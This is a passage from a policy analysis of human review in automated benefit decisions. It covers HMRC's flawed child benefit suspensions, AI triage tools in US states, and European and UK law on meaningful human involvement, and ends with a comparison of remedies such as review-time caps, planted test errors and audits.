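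The PAYE check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated. HMRC stopped payments in the other 3,656 cases and asked the claimants to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61 percent of them ineligible, which means the pilot also stopped payments to more than 1,400 eligible families.

HMRC planned to expand the scheme with staff experienced in checking tax credits, an older benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes judgement, because a payment may be a pension, or wages from an international employer. HMRC considered this too complicated for inexperienced staff and moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks.

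Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every case. New enquiries rose from 219 in the first week to 5,240 in the busiest. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made each decision to suspend. But staff no longer did the main check that could have shown a flag to be wrong, so for most families the review before suspension was nominal, however long it took.

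The National Audit Office found that a shortage of experienced staff was a key reason for moving the check. It does not report how many staff handled the cases or how long they spent on each.

HMRC may have saved little work by skipping the PAYE checks. If a check took 10 minutes (a guess), checking all 23,794 cases would have taken about 4,000 hours, or a year's casework for three people. HMRC later handled more than 22,500 calls from the affected claimants. If those also took 10 minutes each, they would have taken about 3,750 hours.

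Much of the work moved to the families. HMRC sent an untested 14-page form with more than 70 questions to those who appeared to have travelled to the European Economic Area, who were probably the majority. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father whose PAYE records would have shown that he worked at a Tesco supermarket, which he called "the kind of job that you can't really do working from Austria".

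### How many families were eligible

The published figures changed a great deal as HMRC worked through the cases:

| Date of count | Eligible, or payments restored | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | more than 3,600 (15%) | not stated | not stated |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | not stated | not stated |
| January 2026 | about 17,000 (71%) | 1,109 (5%) | 5,600 (24%) |
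| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 9,010 (38%) | 628 (3%) |

The first three counts appear in the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*, Laleye (2025), *HMRC warning*, and PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). The last count comes from the National Audit Office.

Some reports prematurely concluded from the January figures that only 5 percent of the families had claimed wrongly. The conclusion was premature because the 5,600 open cases were people who had not answered HMRC's letters or calls, and ineligible claims generally took longer to confirm. The number of eligible families also fell by about 2,800 between January and April. HMRC may have restored some payments before it finished its enquiries, but the National Audit Office does not explain why the two counts differ.

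Even the April figures give only an approximate error rate. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may still have lived in the UK. From late October it also let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left.

The missing PAYE check, which critics concentrated on, explains only part of the harm. By the end of October, HMRC had trained its new staff to do a simpler version, which cleared 5,327 families. Those families would have kept their payments if staff had done this check from the start. It would not have protected another 8,829 families, whose eligibility HMRC confirmed by other means. They lost money because HMRC stopped payments before it asked for evidence.

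### Parliament, the auditors and the relaunch

In November 2025 Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, said HMRC had made a "costly error" by dropping key checks. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, apologised. At a later hearing she told him it was "an egregious error from a UK government department", according to GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused*.

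HMRC's internal auditors reported in December that nobody senior had been responsible for the scheme and that staff had changed it without enough scrutiny. The National Audit Office agreed in June 2026, but still thought the travel data was useful and urged HMRC not to give up on new methods. It recommended that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it cannot get the staff a scheme was designed for.

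HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. The small sum is a poor measure of the harm, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything.

The scheme restarted in March 2026. Staff now check PAYE records first, and families have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how every case was handled. In late April, HMRC increased the number of new enquiries to 100 a week.

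HMRC will find it harder to keep reviews this careful if it still wants the savings it promised. It expects long-term savings to stay broadly the same, and these were based on finding about 75,000 ineligible claims by 2029–30. It has found 9,010 so far, so it would need to find roughly 16,500 a year for four years. In the first two rounds, excluding the PAYE cases, between half and three-fifths of enquiries found an ineligible claim. At that rate, HMRC would have to open about 520 to 650 enquiries a week. It says it will bring in experienced officers gradually and expand only when it is confident in the process.

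### Using AI to clear backlogs

Shortly before this period, Wisconsin's unemployment agency used AI to address a backlog of claims. Ho and colleagues report that the state had hired more than 1,300 people during the pandemic but still had 770,000 claims waiting. With Google, it trained a model on past decisions to score claims that were on hold because the agency could not immediately verify eligibility. If a claim scored high enough, the system removed the hold and the agency paid the claim. The system left the rest for staff.

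The agency said this eliminated the backlog in a month. Staff still decided every claim the model did not clear, and officials stressed that the agency denied no one benefits because of the tool. This protects claimants better than Michigan's fraud system did, because a person reviews uncertain cases before the agency refuses anyone. It also leaves staff with fewer cases and therefore more time for the difficult ones.

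State auditors projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent over the AI tool's six months of use, although the official in charge said that it "made no mistakes". They also found that the agency had tested the tool's accuracy only at the start. Someone approved by mistake gets money quickly, but the agency may later demand it back. Federal scores for human decisions show problems in 29 to 33 percent, but those figures include faults such as a poor explanation, so it is unclear whether staff would have done better.

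The model may also have done less of the work than the claim suggests. It removed 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021, which Ho and colleagues estimate was less than a quarter of all holds removed in that time.

More recent projects mostly prepare cases for staff. In Georgia, bots already review applications for food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, before a caseworker sees them, according to the broadcaster GPB. According to the state's plan for reducing its backlog, more automation would help. Georgia's bots for food-aid renewals flag mismatches between the form and the state's records for staff to review. When Connecticut introduced a similar bot, however, the average time to a decision rose. Officials thought that poorly trained staff had distrusted the bot and repeated its work.

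Michigan has begun using AI to check food-aid payments before it issues them. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that an official told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months, far more than a team could read in a year. In about 1,500 reads, it had found more than $150,000 of potential errors, or roughly $100 per read. The state says all applications are subject to review, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). But the official's figures do not show how many potential errors staff confirmed or how long their reviews took. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state for more details.

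### The case for faster review

A slow review by a person can also do serious harm. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out that tens of thousands of US veterans died while waiting for decisions on their applications for care. They add that nearly half of food-aid denials in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice, even though people made those decisions. In early 2024 the US Department of Agriculture warned 44 governors that their states were falling behind on important measures of how they run food aid, according to Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024).

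An agency should therefore compare an AI system with the service people actually get, not with an ideal review. Martin and colleagues also argue that safeguards should depend on how much the system decides. A program that finds documents for an officer needs less supervision than one that recommends a ruling.

Good software drafts could leave more time for hard cases. Suppose a referee has 30 hours a week for rulings and spends three hours on each of ten appeals. If the drafts let her finish the eight easiest in half an hour each, she has 13 hours for each of the other two. But with the same software, her manager could expect 60 rulings a week at half an hour each, and the hard cases would get less time than before.

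Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend that agencies budget for oversight when they adopt AI and give staff enough time and support to overturn the AI's decisions. An agency that treats all the time saved as a cost saving has no money left to pay for this oversight.

### Data that would show which effect prevails

Comparing an office before and after it adopts AI can be misleading. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a model that drafts follow-up questions for Colorado's unemployment staff, who use them to find out why a claimant left a job. Staff rated the model highly, and the questions they wrote with it were much better than those in old files. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, staff without the model did just as well and just as fast, so the improvement over the old files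 did not come from the model. Staff may have been more careful because they were in a study.

Nevada could run a similar trial by assigning appeals at random, some with a draft and some without. Software would record how long the referee spent on each. Other referees would then decide a sample of appeals from both groups again, using the full record but without seeing the draft or the first ruling. To detect a rise in wrong rulings from 10 to 15 percent, the department would need to recheck about 700 appeals in each group.

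If the drafts cut waiting times and error rates stayed the same, the agency's case would be strong. If errors rose mainly where the draft was wrong and the referee had spent only a few minutes on it, haste would be a likely cause. If referees missed as many wrong drafts when they took half an hour, automation bias would be the better explanation. The time records would also show whether referees spent more time on hard appeals than before.

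The most useful figure missing for the child benefit scheme is how long eligible families went without money. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long it took, on average, to restore a payment. It had completed 76 percent of the enquiries into eligible claims by mid-November 2025 and 93 percent by the end of December, so some eligible families waited more than two months.

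## Legal tests of meaningful human review and what they say about time

HMRC told auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to suspend each family's child benefit. In Europe, the legal weight of such a statement depends on whether the staff had real influence on the decision. Courts and regulators have found ways to test this, and some regulators warn about time pressure. But none of the main laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload for reviewers of benefit flags.

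### Article 22 and token involvement

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. An EU directive extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept it in Article 22.

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a social benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. The last exception matters most to public agencies, because a legislature can authorise automated benefit decisions as long as the law includes suitable safeguards.

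Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by having a clerk click "approve" and claiming that a person decided. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in joint guidelines, which they adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under those guidelines, token involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

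The guidelines set no minimum review time, but a very short review can still fail their test. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once without opening a file, as at Cigna, has not considered the relevant data, whatever authority he has. The test is harder to apply to an officer who spends four minutes on a file that needs 40 minutes, because she has considered some of the data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union widened Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a fraud score from an outside supplier might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it, even if they sign the letter. A court would then have to establish how much the score influenced the caseworkers, which is harder than checking whether they signed.

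### How a court looked behind Uber's reviewers

The best-known ruling on a company's claim of human review concerns Uber drivers. Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, that the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had made the decision without meaningful human intervention, while Uber cited its human reviewers.

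In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers and found that the reviews were only a symbolic act (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). Uber had no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It also did not make clear to the court what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

This evidence concerns what the reviewers did and who they were, not how long they took, so the ruling is useful when nobody logged review times. A court can usually tell from the correspondence whether anyone asked the accused person for an explanation. The same approach would count against the Dutch tax office for its missing reminders, or against HMRC for stopping payments before it asked families for evidence. But it might not catch a reviewer who contacts everyone and then has no time to read the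 answers.

The court also ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors had led to the decisions and how much weight each carried, and it rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. A district court later found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers. The penalties were for withholding an explanation, not for inadequate review, and came to €584,000 according to the drivers' union (ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

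In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a much larger fine of €825 million on Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

The dispute was partly about when human review took place. Uber had temporarily suspended drivers its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It told Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that these suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. The regulator's deputy chair replied that drivers had suddenly lost all their income. The two sides also disagreed about whether a computer had permanently removed drivers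 with low ratings. Uber said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts for low ratings in 2021, and that it would appeal.

If the fine is upheld, European agencies will find it hard to argue that freezing a payment is only a preliminary step that needs no reviewer. California's unemployment agency, which the GDPR does not cover, froze 1.1 million claims in this way.

### Dutch guidance and the EU's AI Act

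Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has also written the most direct official statements about time. In its draft guidance of March 2025, it listed daily targets among the threats to meaningful review but declined to name an ideal number of minutes. In the notice announcing the consultation, it warned that an employee who is "hindered by time constraints" (in translation) may reach a different decision (PONT Data&Privacy's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*).

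The Dutch Data Protection Authority published the final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it covers organisations in every sector and expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. This last requirement affects staffing because an officer limited to the computer's data can finish in minutes, but finding out what the computer missed may require writing to an employer and waiting for a reply.

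During the consultation, organisations asked whether the guidance would be binding or only advisory (PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*). Such guidance shows how a regulator reads Article 22, but a court may read the article differently. A claimant therefore cannot win just by proving that an officer had a daily target, but she could use the target as evidence that nobody properly considered her case.

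The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets more specific duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens drew on this article in its draft.

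Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A regulator could reasonably read "necessary support" to include enough time and colleagues, but the article mentions neither.

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification such as live facial recognition. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for benefit flags, but two reviewers can both be rushed, and the second may rely on the first.

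These high-risk duties will not apply before December 2027. They may also miss many of the systems that did the most harm, since the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Michigan's logic trees and Australia's income averaging arguably fit that description.

### The UK's new definition

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put the test into statute. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits. The Act contains nothing about time, staffing or caseloads.

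At the same time, the Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. The old UK rule banned significant decisions that were solely automated, with a few exceptions. The new rule generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and gives them access to a human reviewer on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which would affect many disability benefits.

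An agency short of reviewers can therefore drop the human check before the decision and review only the cases of people who complain, though it could review those thoroughly. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), would give the agency a month to act on each request, and up to two months more if it was complex.

Under the ICO's draft, meaningful involvement means that a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, be trained to understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. None of these criteria mentions time spent or workload. The organisation should also record how a person was involved, but the draft does not include a recommendation to record how long they were involved.

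The ICO says human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. By that standard, HMRC checked payroll records too late for the families whose payments had already stopped. HMRC could reply that an employee had approved each suspension. The dispute would then be about whether an employee who had not looked at the payroll records had considered the relevant data.

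The draft leaves a gap for systems that apply simple rules. It treats something as a decision only if the system evaluates personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that a person has set. A fraud score clearly involves evaluation. A program that stops every payment where two databases disagree is harder to classify, although the claimant loses the same money in either case.

The ICO came closest to discussing workload in its findings on recruitment. Employers who claimed that managers reviewed the software's scores could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on those scores when there were many applications.

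That finding casts doubt on surveys in which organisations describe their own checks. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 percent reported significant checking. Because these figures are self-reported, they do not show how many of the checks would satisfy the ICO.

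The Act lets ministers make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could, for example, rule out batch approvals or decide that a quick check is enough. Parliament would have to approve such regulations.

The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a reviewer could have clicked "reject" but never opened the file. The contrast suggests that "meaningful" in the general rule must require more than an opportunity to intervene.

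The ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts must take into account. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO consulted on its draft guidance on automated decisions until May 2026 and planned to finish it that summer, but in November it still described the guidance as forthcoming (ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026)).

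### Australia after the royal commission

Australia had no equivalent of Article 22. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor and audit them. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

A narrower reform is already law. From December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially contribute to. Robodebt's recipients might have learned from such a policy that a computer had calculated their debts, but they would not have learned whether an officer had checked the result or how many other reviews the officer had to finish that day.

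### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thinks that laws like these rest on the mistaken assumption that a person can catch an algorithm's errors. In his reading, the great majority of research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Twenty of the 41 policies he surveyed simply restrict solely automated decisions, which he considers the least demanding approach, and the other 21 rest on the same assumption.

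Green draws a second, more political conclusion from this. A rule that permits an algorithm as long as a person oversees it makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can adopt the system without proving that it works, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior official who approved the result. HMRC's statement that staff had made every suspension decision shows how this could happen. The statement was true, but the people who redesigned the process had more influence on the outcome than the temporary staff who carried it out.

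Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they can oversee the algorithm effectively and that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would then publish its case, and could not use the algorithm until the public had a chance to review the case and the proposal was approved. At the first stage, Green would reject any algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even if a person were in charge.

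This would probably have stopped Robodebt. The department automated income averaging without properly evaluating the manual phase, so it could not have shown that officers caught wrong debts. HMRC is a harder case because it ran a pilot in which experienced officers checked payroll records first. Approval based on that pilot would have protected families only if the approval had lapsed when HMRC replaced the officers and moved the check.

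Testing human review before relying on it takes time, and in March 2020 unemployment agencies had only days to adapt their systems. An agency could also run the test under easy conditions, using volunteers who know that researchers are watching, and then give its actual staff three times as many cases. Green's requirement is therefore much stronger if the evidence has to come from reviewers working at the planned caseload.

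### The reply that good conditions make review work

Others accept much of this criticism but are less pessimistic. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees that simply adding a person does not make oversight effective, but sets out practical measures to improve it. CAIDP, a policy group that commented on the Dutch draft, argues that intervention has to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable" and needs organisational support. On this view, reviewers often fail because they lack the time, training or authority that agencies could give them.

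There is some evidence for this. In experiments, more time helped people reject wrong advice, mainly when they had information that contradicted it.

The two positions differ mostly on what an agency should do when there is no evidence either way. Green would keep the agency from using the system. Someone who trusts good working conditions might let the agency start using it with trained reviewers and reasonable caseloads. Green's default is more convincing for a flag that can stop someone's income, because claimants are harmed by errors the agency has not yet found. It is less convincing for a tool like Wisconsin's, which could approve claims but only staff could refuse them.

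### Comparing the remedies

Agencies or legislators could protect review time directly, or they could measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Each approach has weaknesses that an agency under pressure could exploit.

| Remedy | How someone could game it | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Leave a file open while doing other work | None known at the agencies described above |
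| Cap on flags per officer | Add untrained staff, or count a whole group as one case | US limit for laboratory staff who screen slides for cancer |
| Logged review time | Leave files open, or open documents without reading them | Cigna's scorecard and Robodebt's whiteboard |
| Planted test errors | Plant only obvious errors, or warn staff in advance | Airport baggage screening |
| Audits of upheld flags | Have auditors reread the same incomplete file | Michigan's re-examination of its fraud findings |

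A minimum review time is easy to explain but wasteful, because flags differ so much. Suppose that in the hypothetical office with ten officers, half of the year's 20,000 flags are simple typing errors that an officer can resolve in 2 minutes. A 10-minute minimum would waste 8 minutes on each of them, or about a tenth of the office's working time, which officers could have spent on difficult cases.

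A cap avoids this, since officers can still divide their time as they see fit. US laboratory rules let one person screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, or almost 5 minutes per slide. The rules also forbid laboratories from using the limit as a performance target. A benefit agency would need the same prohibition, or managers could turn a maximum of ten cases a day into a requirement to finish ten. It would also need a rule for cases above the cap, because if payments stay frozen while flags wait, protecting officers' time makes claimants wait longer for their money.

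Logs cost little because the software often exists already, as it did in Michigan, but managers can misuse the results. Team leaders in Australia reportedly displayed how long each officer took, which put pressure on the slow ones. An agency that wanted careful work would instead recheck the cases that officers had finished unusually fast. Publishing only office-wide figures would make it harder to punish individuals for taking longer.

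Airports already test screeners with planted errors, using software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A benefit office could use invented claimants, so a missed error would harm nobody. If the ten officers each received 100 planted flags a year and spent 40 minutes on each, the test would take about 667 hours, or half of one officer's working year. An officer who caught 80 of the 100 would probably have a true rate between 72 and 88 percent. But an invented claimant cannot easily answer a phone call, so this method mostly tests how well officers read a file.

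Audits can check the part of the work that planted errors miss. An independent team would draw a random sample of upheld flags and contact the claimant or employer again. At two hours per case, auditing 300 cases would take 600 hours. If 5 percent of the sampled flags proved wrong, the true error rate among all upheld flags would probably lie between about 2.5 and 7.5 percent.

Michigan's re-examination was much larger but came years too late for many people, and the agency did it itself. HMRC acted sooner when it restarted its child benefit checks and had a separate team look at how staff handled every case. An audit should also include some flags that officers rejected. Otherwise officers could get a perfect score by clearing every doubtful case, much as Michigan's staff were reportedly urged to do in 2020.
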